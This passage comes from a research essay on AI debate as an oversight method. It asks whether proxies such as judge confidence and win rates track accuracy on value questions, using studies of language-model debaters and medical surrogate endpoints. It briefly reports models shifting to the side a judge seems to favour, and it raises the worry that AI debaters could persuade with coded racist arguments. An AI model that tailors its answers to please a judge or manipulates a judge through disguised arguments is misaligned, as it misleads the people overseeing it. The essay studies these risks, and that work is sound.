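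Liberals and conservatives might be expected to draw on different considerations, so Koriat and Adiv used the students' answers to divide them into a more liberal and a more conservative half. Both halves were more confident when they agreed with the majority of the whole sample, by 14 points in the more liberal half and 17 in the more conservative half. But these were psychology students at one university, and the two halves may have had much more in common than Maya's and Tom's parties do.

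Social pressure is another possible cause, since people may hesitate to express an opinion they know is unpopular. But Koriat and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to be more confident in the majority's answer even when they are mistaken about which answer the majority prefers.

The pattern is weaker where people differ in lasting ways. To test such a case, Koriat and colleagues asked 57 people whether 132 statements were true of them, such as "I hate to change my plans at the last minute". The table compares first-round confidence in the three experiments.

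| Questions about | Average size of majority | Confidence in majority answer | Confidence in minority answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social attitudes | 78% | 77.8 | 62.3 | 15.5 |
| Personal preferences | 70% | 82.1 | 76.7 | 5.4 |
| One's own personality | 72% | 76.2 | 72.1 | 4.1 |

The gap also tends to grow with the size of the majority, which may explain part of the difference between attitudes and the other two. A better comparison is between two things that confidence might reflect: how often other people give the same answer, and how often the person gives it again. When people judged which of two lines was longer, both mattered about equally. With preferences, students were 22 points more confident when they gave their own usual answer than when they gave a different one, but only 5 points more confident when they gave the majority's answer than when they gave the minority's.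 In the personality experiment, the standardised weights were 0.29 for a person's own consistency and 0.01 for agreement with others. If people's values on a question differ as stably as their personalities, Maya's confidence may help a lot in predicting how she will vote next week and very little in predicting how Tom will.

The link can also vary from one question to the next. In *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, Koriat and Yehudai (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 24 people studied pairs of words and rated how likely they were to remember them. People with strong expectations tended to share other people's expectations when the two words were closely related (a correlation of 0.48) but not when they were unrelated (0.04), presumably because each person then relied on private associations. Moral questions may vary in a similar way. People might all think of much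 the same things when asked about lying to a friend, but of their own relatives when asked about euthanasia.

### From popular answers to correct ones

These results support part of the argument for transfer. Confidence is higher for popular answers on questions of taste and politics, as it is on factual questions. But using confidence as a proxy for accuracy also requires popular answers to be correct.

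Suppose the majority's answer is correct on a share $m$ of the questions. Let $h$ be the share of confident verdicts that side with the majority, and $l$ the share of hesitant verdicts that do. If $h$ and $l$ are the same whether or not the majority is right, confident verdicts are correct with probability $hm+(1-h)(1-m)$. Replacing $h$ with $l$ gives the probability for hesitant verdicts, and the difference between the two is

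$$(h-l)(2m-1).$$

For example, suppose 80% of confident verdicts and 60% of hesitant ones side with the majority.

| Share of questions on which the majority is right | Accuracy of confident verdicts | Accuracy of hesitant verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 46% |

The verdicts and confidence ratings could be the same in all three rows. Koriat's work on preferences and attitudes gives some reason to think that $h$ is greater than $l$ on value questions, but it provides no information about $m$.

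On factual questions, an experimenter can count how often the majority is right. It usually is, partly because people who are wrong about facts often find out. Someone who misremembers a timetable misses the bus and is less likely to make the same mistake again. But people who give too little weight to other people's health may never experience anything that would correct them. If Enoch's ancient Greeks were wrong about slavery, and their confidence worked as it did for Koriat's students, those who felt surest were probably wrong more often than those who hesitated.

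If the correct answer depends on the judge, then so does $m$. For Tom, $m$ would be the share of questions on which the majority's answer fits his values. In a city where most people share Maya's values, Tom's $m$ could be below half for questions about cars, even if it is close to 100% for questions about whether to fund hospitals.

Koriat and Yehudai argue that researchers have judged confidence by the wrong standard, and that they should test whether it predicts that a person, or other people, would make the same choice again. They recommend reporting this alongside accuracy. By that standard, confidence does well on value questions. In the attitudes experiment, students' average first-round confidence was 77 for opinions they went on to repeat at least three times out of six, and 54 for opinions they repeated less often.

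This could help an experimenter measure fidelity, because low confidence would help identify verdicts Tom is likely to reverse, without asking him twice. Like retesting, checking his confidence would miss mistakes he makes every time.

Debate could also change what confidence measures. In Koriat's experiments, the considerations came from the person's own memory, but in a debate or a consultancy other people supply many of them. If his account is right, a consultant who gives Tom seven considerations in favour of the ban should make him confident whether or not they are any good, and an opponent who adds some against it should make him less confident. This would fit the debates on COVID-19, where the confidence of mainstream judges who stayed wrong rose about half as much with two debaters as with one consultant. But Tom's confidence would then depend partly on how many considerations each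 side gave him.

### How stable are language models' moral opinions?

In many debate experiments, the judges and most of the debaters are language models. The most direct evidence on how consistently these models answer value questions comes from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Before the debates began, Carro and colleagues had to find out what each debater believed. They collected 300 scenarios, of which 200 came from MoralChoice, a set of dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023, and the rest were other moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion. In one scenario, a scientist realises that the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction and has to decide whether to keep working on it.

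o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question several times. Carro and colleagues used entropy to measure how much the answers varied. The maximum possible entropy was 1.10, for answers divided equally among the two options and a refusal to choose. The average entropy ranged from 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.021 for o3. One different answer out of six gives an entropy of 0.45, so a model would average 0.011 if it gave a single different answer on about one question in forty.

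The models' answers were much less stable when the questions were reworded. Carro and colleagues dropped any scenario on which at least one of the four models changed its answer when the wording changed, which left only 145 of the 300. On average, each model changed its answer on somewhere between about 13% of the scenarios, if no two models changed on the same one, and 52%, if all four changed on the same ones. Either way, asking a model the same question again in the same words makes its opinions look much more stable than they are. The students in Koriat's experiments were also very stable, repeating 97% of their first preferences and 94% of their first attitudes, but he never changed the wording.

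Carro and colleagues also grouped the remaining scenarios by the moral rules in conflict. Whenever obeying the law conflicted with keeping a promise, for example, the models chose the law. This is consistent, but anyone who thinks some promises matter more than some minor laws would say the models were making the same mistake each time.

Kabir and colleagues (2025), whose work Carro and colleagues discuss, look instead at whether a model keeps defending its position when someone argues against it, and treat this as a sign of how deep its belief is. Before some of the debates in their experiment, Carro and colleagues described a judge who would probably disagree with the model and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed to favour, and switched much less often without a description of the judge. This switching could suggest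 shallow beliefs by Kabir and colleagues' standard, but it may also have been a tactic, because the models were told to win.

### Debaters who argue for what they believe

Carro and colleagues then had every pair of models debate the 145 scenarios, with each model arguing both sides. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates without playing any character. The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously in one format and took turns in the other. The table gives each model's win rate against each opponent in the simultaneous debates.

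| | against o3 | against Claude Sonnet 4 | against GPT-4o | against Gemini 2.0 Flash | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 61% | 69% | 80% | +111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | – | 56% | 63% | +13 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 44% | – | 56% | −35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 37% | 44% | – | −88 |

Win rates on moral questions can therefore produce an orderly ranking, as they did in debates about short stories. When the models took turns, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 again came first and second, while the other two swapped places. The judge also showed a bias unrelated to the quality of the arguments, favouring whoever spoke second in every pairing except o3 against Gemini.

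All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for the side they already believed in. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They point out that experiments on factual questions treat a debater as lying if its answer is wrong, although a person who believes a falsehood isn't lying when they state it. On their reading, belief matters on value questions in a similar way to truth on factual questions.

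A simpler explanation is that the judge had learned much the same opinions as the debaters. Suppose the side the judge already favours wins 85% of the time, whoever argues for it, and a debater shares the judge's opinion on 90% of the scenarios. Against an equally skilled opponent, the debater would win 78% of debates when arguing for its own belief and 22% when arguing against it. It would have this advantage even if it argued no better for positions it believed.

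The 90% in this example is a guess, because Carro and colleagues didn't measure the judge's opinions beforehand. The 85% is close to their result for the simultaneous debates, where the judge chose the same side in an average of 84.5% of the 24 verdicts on each scenario. Since the debaters argued both sides, differences in their skill can't explain why one side kept winning. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's existing opinions played a substantial part.

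In consultancy, the judge chose the same side less often, 77.7% of the time. Verdicts were also steadier in debate than in consultancy in the experiment on COVID-19 claims, and debate was more accurate there. On moral questions, the steadier verdicts might only mean that two opposing debaters were less able than one consultant to change an opinion the judge already held.

One side may also have kept winning because it had the better arguments. In one scenario, a personal trainer must decide whether to claim qualifications they don't have. Doing so would be wrong according to most people and most moral theories. When the answer is this obvious, the side the debater believes in, the side the judge prefers and the right side are probably all the same, so a win for that side fits both explanations. Dropping every scenario on which a model wavered may have left a larger share of these easy cases.

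Other results are better explained by shared opinions. In consultancy, where there was no opponent to refute a lie, models also did better when arguing for their own beliefs. And if belief worked as truth did in the debates about short stories, we would expect more persuasive debaters to gain more from arguing for what they believe. But when the models took turns, the gain was relatively small for both o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini, one of the two weakest. The four debaters show no sign of a trend, though four are too few to rule one out.

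The ratings of argument quality also count against the parallel with truth. GPT-5-chat compared the arguments in pairs without being told which ones matched the debater's belief, and it tended to rate those against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. We would expect the opposite if debaters won with their own beliefs because those beliefs were easier to support. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one doesn't believe takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI. The ratings may also reflect GPT-5-chat's own preferences, and they couldn't account for how well an argument answered an opponent, because GPT-5-chat read each argument outside its debate.

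Shared opinions seem the more likely explanation for most of the advantage. A judge who had learned the same mistaken opinions as the debaters would have produced much the same win rates. An experimenter who saw only those rates would still find them encouraging, because the debaters did best when they argued sincerely.

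## What evidence could settle whether the relationship transfers?

The models that won Carro and colleagues' debates on moral dilemmas may have won because they were right or because the judge shared their opinions. To find out which, an experimenter would need to know which answers were right. If a panel of ethicists usually agreed with the winning answers, a sceptic could object that the ethicists may share the judge's prejudices. Checking the ethicists against the public, or against their own views a year later, would be open to the same objection. Any criterion for the right answer to a value question can be doubted in this way, because it may reflect shared opinions rather than correctness.

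*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes a related point about AI systems that grade text. A grader's agreement with a set of labels can't show whether that agreement means anything, because that depends on the labels. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the same problem in training AI systems to do safety research. If nobody can grade a hard task, there is no direct way to measure whether training on an easier one carries over. They suggest either understanding generalisation well enough to predict it, or getting better at grading the hard task.

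Researchers don't always check this step even when they could. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) examined 40 papers on AI safety evaluation and on routing (choosing which model should answer a request). It describes papers that assume, without testing, that a convenient label tracks the quality it stands for.

A criterion doesn't have to be beyond doubt to be useful, as long as it and the proxy go wrong for different reasons. Suppose judges give the right answer to two-option questions with probability $a$, and the criterion is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the judges do. The share of verdicts that match the criterion is

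$$e + (1-2e)a.$$

If the criterion is wrong a fifth of the time, a debate format with 60% accuracy matches it 56% of the time, and a format with 80% accuracy matches it 68% of the time. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the better format still scores higher. But if the ethicists and the judges share a prejudice, a format that strengthens it will raise both the win rate and the match with the criterion, and the experimenter will mistake this for an improvement.

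*A Judge Should Know What Changed* explains how a test can fail when researchers ask a language model for a sound moral argument and a flawed one, and label each by the instruction that produced it. If the text contains traces of the instruction, a grader can match the labels by spotting those traces, without assessing the arguments. Four other designs look more promising.

### Separating values from identity

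Experimenters could test whether values or group identity weakens a proxy by running the same debate formats on factual and value questions. For half the questions of each kind, a person's answer would signal which group they belong to. Experimenters could sort the questions beforehand by asking people outside the experiment how supporters of each party would answer. The table shows how closely the proxy should track accuracy under each explanation.

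| Explanation | Fact, no group | Fact, group | Value, no group | Value, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relationship transfers | Closely | Closely | Closely | Closely |
| Identity weakens it | Closely | Loosely | Closely | Loosely |
| Values weaken it | Closely | Closely | Loosely | Loosely |
| Both weaken it | Closely | Loosely | Loosely | Most loosely |

The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* belongs in the "Fact, group" column, although believing many of its claims may have been only a weak sign of which group a person belonged to. To fill in the other columns, experimenters should use the same judges throughout. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell ask whether people who judge debates well in one domain also do so in others. If they don't, we would have little reason to trust their verdicts on questions where nobody can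 check them.

Factual and value questions also differ in difficulty and familiarity. Pairing them by topic would help control for this, for example by asking both whether a handgun ban reduces crime and whether the city should have one. Experimenters should also check that debates on value questions relied more on values than debates on factual questions did, since AI debaters often appeal to values on factual motions. They could do this with Li and colleagues' method of scoring values.

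This design's main weakness is that it supplies no correct answers for the two value columns, so on its own it can only show whether identity weakens the proxy on factual questions. Experimenters need a criterion from one of the other designs to complete the table.

Differences between columns may also be hard to detect, because even transfer between related factual questions, a much smaller step, is difficult to confirm. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate about one fact helps people judge a related one. For example, judges might read a debate on American policy towards supersonic flight and then decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The change was not statistically significant (p = 1.0), though Carro and colleagues describe it as a benefit that transfers.

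### Assigning values to judges

Economists often run laboratory markets in which they set the value of the goods for each participant. For example, they tell one buyer that a token is worth $5 and another that it is worth $3, then pay each buyer the difference between that value and the price they paid. Vernon Smith, who developed the theory behind this method, called it inducing value. The experimenter knows which trades each buyer should make, even though the tokens are worth nothing outside the laboratory.

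Debate experimenters could assign values to judges in a similar way. In the earlier example, the car ban adds 25,000 hours of travel for each hospital admission it prevents. Suppose the experimenters know this figure but the judges don't. They tell Maya to treat one admission as equal to 50,000 hours and Tom to treat it as equal to 10,000, and promise to pay them for verdicts that fit these values. The debaters then argue about the true figure. The correct verdict for Maya is to support the ban, and for Tom it is to oppose it.

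Experimenters could repeat Khan and colleagues' analysis of debates about short stories with a separate answer key for each judge. If differing values are the only obstacle, more persuasive debaters should again gain more from arguing the side that is correct under the judge's answer key. Agreement should also track accuracy among judges with the same assigned values, but not across the whole panel.

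Someone who thinks debate handles arguments about values badly would instead expect skilled debaters to win by drawing judges away from the values those judges were assigned, for instance by telling Maya that freedom is priceless. Debaters would become more persuasive, but the verdicts would not become more accurate.

Judges' own values may also influence their verdicts. To test this, experimenters could give judges a questionnaire about their values beforehand, then compare those whose assigned values resemble their own with those whose assigned values don't. If the second group makes many more mistakes, the assignment hasn't fully worked.

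Exact exchange rates create another problem, because they turn a moral question into arithmetic. A ranking such as "safety matters more than liberty" is closer to how people think, but it doesn't determine whether preventing one admission justifies 25,000 hours of delay, so making the instructions more realistic also makes the answer key less certain.

The design also rules out arguments that ought to change a judge's values. If Tom is paid to care little about hospital admissions, he has to ignore a good reason to care more. We would therefore learn more from a failure, because a proxy that stopped tracking accuracy even when everyone's values were fixed and known would be hard to trust with judges' real values. A proxy that kept tracking accuracy might still fail when debaters argue about what should matter.

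The closest existing experiment is the one on free will in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, where changing the AI adjudicator's values changed how well each side did. But that comparison doesn't show whether the adjudicator applied its values correctly.

AI judges would make this design cheap, but they may not follow their instructions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured how similar two models' values were as the number of values both models cited divided by the number at least one of them cited. Experimenters could use the same measure to compare the values a judge cites after a debate with the values it was assigned.

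### Comparing quick verdicts with considered ones

Experimenters could ask Tom to judge by his own values instead of assigning him values, and use his later opinion as the criterion. Tom votes on the car ban straight after the debate. Over the next few weeks, he reads the evidence, questions specialists on both sides and compares his verdict with his views on similar cases. He then votes again, and the experimenters count his first verdict as accurate if it matches the second. This procedure approximates reflective equilibrium in a way that people could carry out.

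If a proxy transfers to value questions, judges should be more likely to stand by their verdicts after reflection when the debate scored well on it. A sceptic would expect judges to later abandon the verdicts they reached after hearing the most persuasive debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of an AI system's effect on political opinions had disappeared after five to ten months, so checking after a few weeks may be too early to show whether a verdict lasts.

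The main weakness is that Tom may stand by his first verdict out of pride or habit. Suppose some judges repeat their first verdict and the rest reach their true reflective answer. In one format, 80% of first verdicts are accurate and 10% of judges repeat theirs out of stubbornness. The measured accuracy is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8$, or 82%. In another format, only 60% of first verdicts are accurate, but the debate makes judges more stubborn and 60% of them repeat their verdicts. The measured accuracy is then 84%, so the less accurate format scores higher.

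A control group could reveal this problem. Some judges, chosen at random, would skip the debate and go straight to reflection. If 45% of them ended up supporting the ban, compared with 60% of those who had seen the debate, the experimenters would know that the debate still influenced judges after weeks of thought, and so their considered verdicts weren't independent of it. They wouldn't know whether that influence was good or bad.

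Researchers could also vary the order in which people consider the evidence. If many judges' answers change with the order, those judges may have no settled answer for a proxy to track. Irving and Askell cite the economist Robert Sugden's objection to treating a person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. Weeks of reflection might change Tom's values rather than reveal what they already were.

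### Using questions with part of an answer

Experimenters may know something about the correct answer to a value question without knowing the answer. For example, nobody knows which job applicants deserve a response, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on an applicant's name. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and randomly put White-sounding or African American-sounding names on them. The name changed an applicant's chance of getting a response, even when the résumés were otherwise identical. Irving and Askell propose adding a debate before the decision.

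This is enough to put a lower limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose judges call back 60% of applicants with one set of names and 40% with the other, and the résumés are the same. If half the applicants deserve a call, the judges have made mistakes about at least 10% of each set. If 60% deserve one, they may have made none about the favoured set but must have made mistakes about at least 20% of the other. In general, if the two call-back rates are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the share of wrong verdicts is at least

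$$\frac{|r_A-r_B|}{2}.$$

In this example, at least 10% of verdicts are wrong, whoever deserves a call.

Experimenters could then see whether this minimum falls as the proxy rises. Irving and Askell think debate might help, because an argument for rejecting a candidate because of their name may sound obviously racist once stated. They also warn that AI systems could learn to express such arguments in coded racial language. Then win rates and agreement could both rise as the gap between the names widened. In the extreme case, judges would all call everyone with one kind of name and nobody with the other, so they would agree perfectly while being wrong at least half the time.

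The same test could measure the influence of party loyalty. Judges might debate whether a councillor should resign for giving her brother a job, with her party chosen at random. People may disagree about whether she should resign, but few would openly say the answer depends on her party.

A judge can pass the test and still give wrong verdicts, for example by rejecting every applicant or tossing a coin, because neither method favors one name over another. People may also behave better when they know they are in an experiment, but the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study did not know they were in one.

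Irving and Askell also suggest debates about gambles, such as whether to take a certain $2 or a gamble with a 40% chance of $1 and a 60% chance of $3. The gamble is worth $2.20 on average, but someone who dislikes risk can reasonably take the $2. But if they change their choice when the experimenter describes the same gamble differently, one of the two choices must be a mistake. Such debates may be too easy if a debater can settle them with a short calculation.

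Another test could use moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees. MoralChoice, which supplied 200 of the scenarios Carro and colleagues collected, includes both clear and ambiguous cases. Experimenters could treat the common view on the clear cases as the answer key, though it may be wrong, and see whether stronger debaters make judges more likely to choose it. But it is hard to argue convincingly for an answer that nearly everyone rejects, so a proxy that works on these questions could still fail on the car ban.

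Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing harder judgments with two kinds of task. The first kind has no clear rules for marking, but specialists can judge the results easily while other people can't. The second kind comes from research projects that people completed after an AI system's training data ended, so the system can't have learned the outcome. These tasks wouldn't be value questions, but they would show whether a proxy still works when a judge has to weigh considerations instead of checking a quotation.

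No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used any of these four designs to test whether a proxy transfers. Carro and colleagues came closest with their debates on moral dilemmas, but they had no criterion to check the proxies against. They also point out that it is very difficult to give debaters an advantage over the judge in moral reasoning, whereas on factual questions the debaters can be given a story that the judge can't see.

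### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

An experimenter with a good criterion could still validate a proxy badly. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Because it can take years to see whether a drug helps patients live longer, they often measure something they can observe sooner, such as blood pressure. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, use the standard term "surrogate endpoint" for a measure meant to substitute for how patients feel, function or survive.

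A surrogate measure can improve while patients get worse. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. The researchers first found patients in whom a drug suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo.

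NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90% with the drugs and 95% without them. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that earlier data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of this danger, and attributes its discovery to randomisation and the placebo group.

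Extra heartbeats did help predict which patients would die, but the drugs could also cause dangerous heart rhythms, an effect on survival that the count of extra beats didn't capture. Similarly, a debater can raise a win rate by reminding judges of their party. In debates about short stories, verified quotations make it harder to win by arguing for a false answer, but debates about values may have no equivalent.

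Weir and Taylor distinguish an individual-level relationship, in which patients with a better surrogate also do better, from a trial-level one, in which treatments that improve the surrogate more also help patients more. According to guidance they quote from NICE, which advises the British health service on treatments, the individual-level relationship is not enough on its own, particularly if it comes from a single trial.

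The difference matters in debate too. Suppose an experimenter uses confidence as a proxy and compares two formats.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that are confident | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy of confident verdicts | 80% | 65% |
| Accuracy of hesitant verdicts | 60% | 45% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 61% |

In both formats, confident verdicts are 20 points more accurate than hesitant ones. But an experimenter who used confidence to choose between the formats would choose the less accurate one, and testing confidence only within each format would not reveal this problem.

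In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. The surrogate must predict the final outcome, and it must capture the whole effect of the treatment on that outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about how the patient will do. For debate, this becomes

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{proxy, format}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{proxy}).$$

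Confidence fails this test in the example, because a confident verdict is right 80% of the time in one format and 65% in the other. Prentice also required that an effect on the surrogate change the final outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls his criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

Medical researchers now often combine many trials to test whether a surrogate predicts the final outcome. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on both, then measure how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome. They can also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would let them conclude that patients also benefit. For debate, each comparison between two formats would count as a trial. If agreement between judges rose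 by 3 points, for instance, experimenters could say whether that was enough to expect better verdicts.

All these methods need data on both the proxy and the real outcome. *proxymate* (2026), which describes a tool Meta uses to test proxies for its own measurements, says researchers must observe both in the same population. In several cases, the tool was useful mainly because it rejected proxies that people would otherwise have used to make decisions.

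A correlation from one population may not hold in another, even if the proxy works in exactly the same way. Suppose a format's score on the proxy is its accuracy plus the effect of unrelated influences, such as party loyalty. If accuracy varies between formats with standard deviation $\sigma_T$ and the other influences vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma_U$, the correlation between proxy and accuracy is

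$$r = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_U^2}}.$$

If $\sigma_T$ is 8 points and $\sigma_U$ is 6, the correlation is 0.8. On value questions, the formats might differ less in accuracy and more in how much they provoke party loyalty. If $\sigma_T$ is 3 and $\sigma_U$ is 15, the correlation drops to 0.2. An extra point of accuracy adds one point to the proxy in both cases, but in the second, other influences account for most of the differences in the proxy between formats.

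Doctors can eventually find out whether patients lived longer. Weir and Taylor recommend more use of conditional approval, in which regulators approve a drug because of its effect on a surrogate and then reassess it in trials that measure the final outcome. No such outcome can settle the car ban question, so experimenters would have to rely on assigned values, considered verdicts or partial answers.

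### How large a study would have to be

Since a proxy has to rank debate protocols correctly, the number of protocols matters as well as the number of verdicts. Suppose experimenters test ten protocols on factual questions and find a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and accuracy. To see how precise this is, they can use Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ protocols. For $r=0.8$ and $n=10$, $z$ is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.38. Converting the ends of the 95% interval back gives correlations from 0.34 to 0.95. With only five protocols, the interval would run from −0.28 to 0.99, so the experimenters couldn't even be sure that the proxy points in the right direction.

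They then test ten other protocols on value questions and find a correlation of only 0.2. Most people would say that the relationship had broken down. But the test statistic for the difference is

$$\frac{1.10-0.20}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{7}}} \approx 1.7,$$

which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. It would be a serious mistake to report this result as evidence that the proxy transfers, because a study this small could easily miss a near-total collapse.

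The next table gives the number of protocols that experimenters would need for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.8.

| True correlation on value questions | Protocols needed for each kind of question |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 |
| 0.5 | About 55 |
| 0.7 | About 300 |

Showing that the proxy works well on value questions would take fewer protocols than showing that it works equally well on factual and value questions. If sixteen protocols gave a correlation of 0.8 on value questions, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.50 to 0.93. That would rule out a very weak relationship, provided the criterion was sound.

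These figures assume that the experimenters know each protocol's accuracy exactly. If the true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from 100 verdicts has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the protocols' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, this error would reduce a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.59. With 400 verdicts per protocol, the correlation would fall only to about 0.73, but experimenters would still need 32 protocols for each kind of question instead of 23 to detect the largest fall in the table.

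That comes to 25,600 verdicts, compared with 896 sessions in the COVID-19 experiment. Those sessions took about eleven minutes each, so at that rate people would spend nearly 4,700 hours judging. The study would have to be larger if judges and questions appeared more than once, because the verdicts would no longer be independent. Testing all four columns of the identity design would double its size, and giving judges weeks to reflect would take far more time.

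A study of this size is already practical with AI judges. In their experiments on scientific and technological developments, Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by language models but only 507 by people. Debate helped the people but gave no comparable benefit to the models in most settings. For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Experimenters could use AI judges to choose which designs and proxies to test, but they would still need thousands of human verdicts to learn whether a proxy works for human judges.
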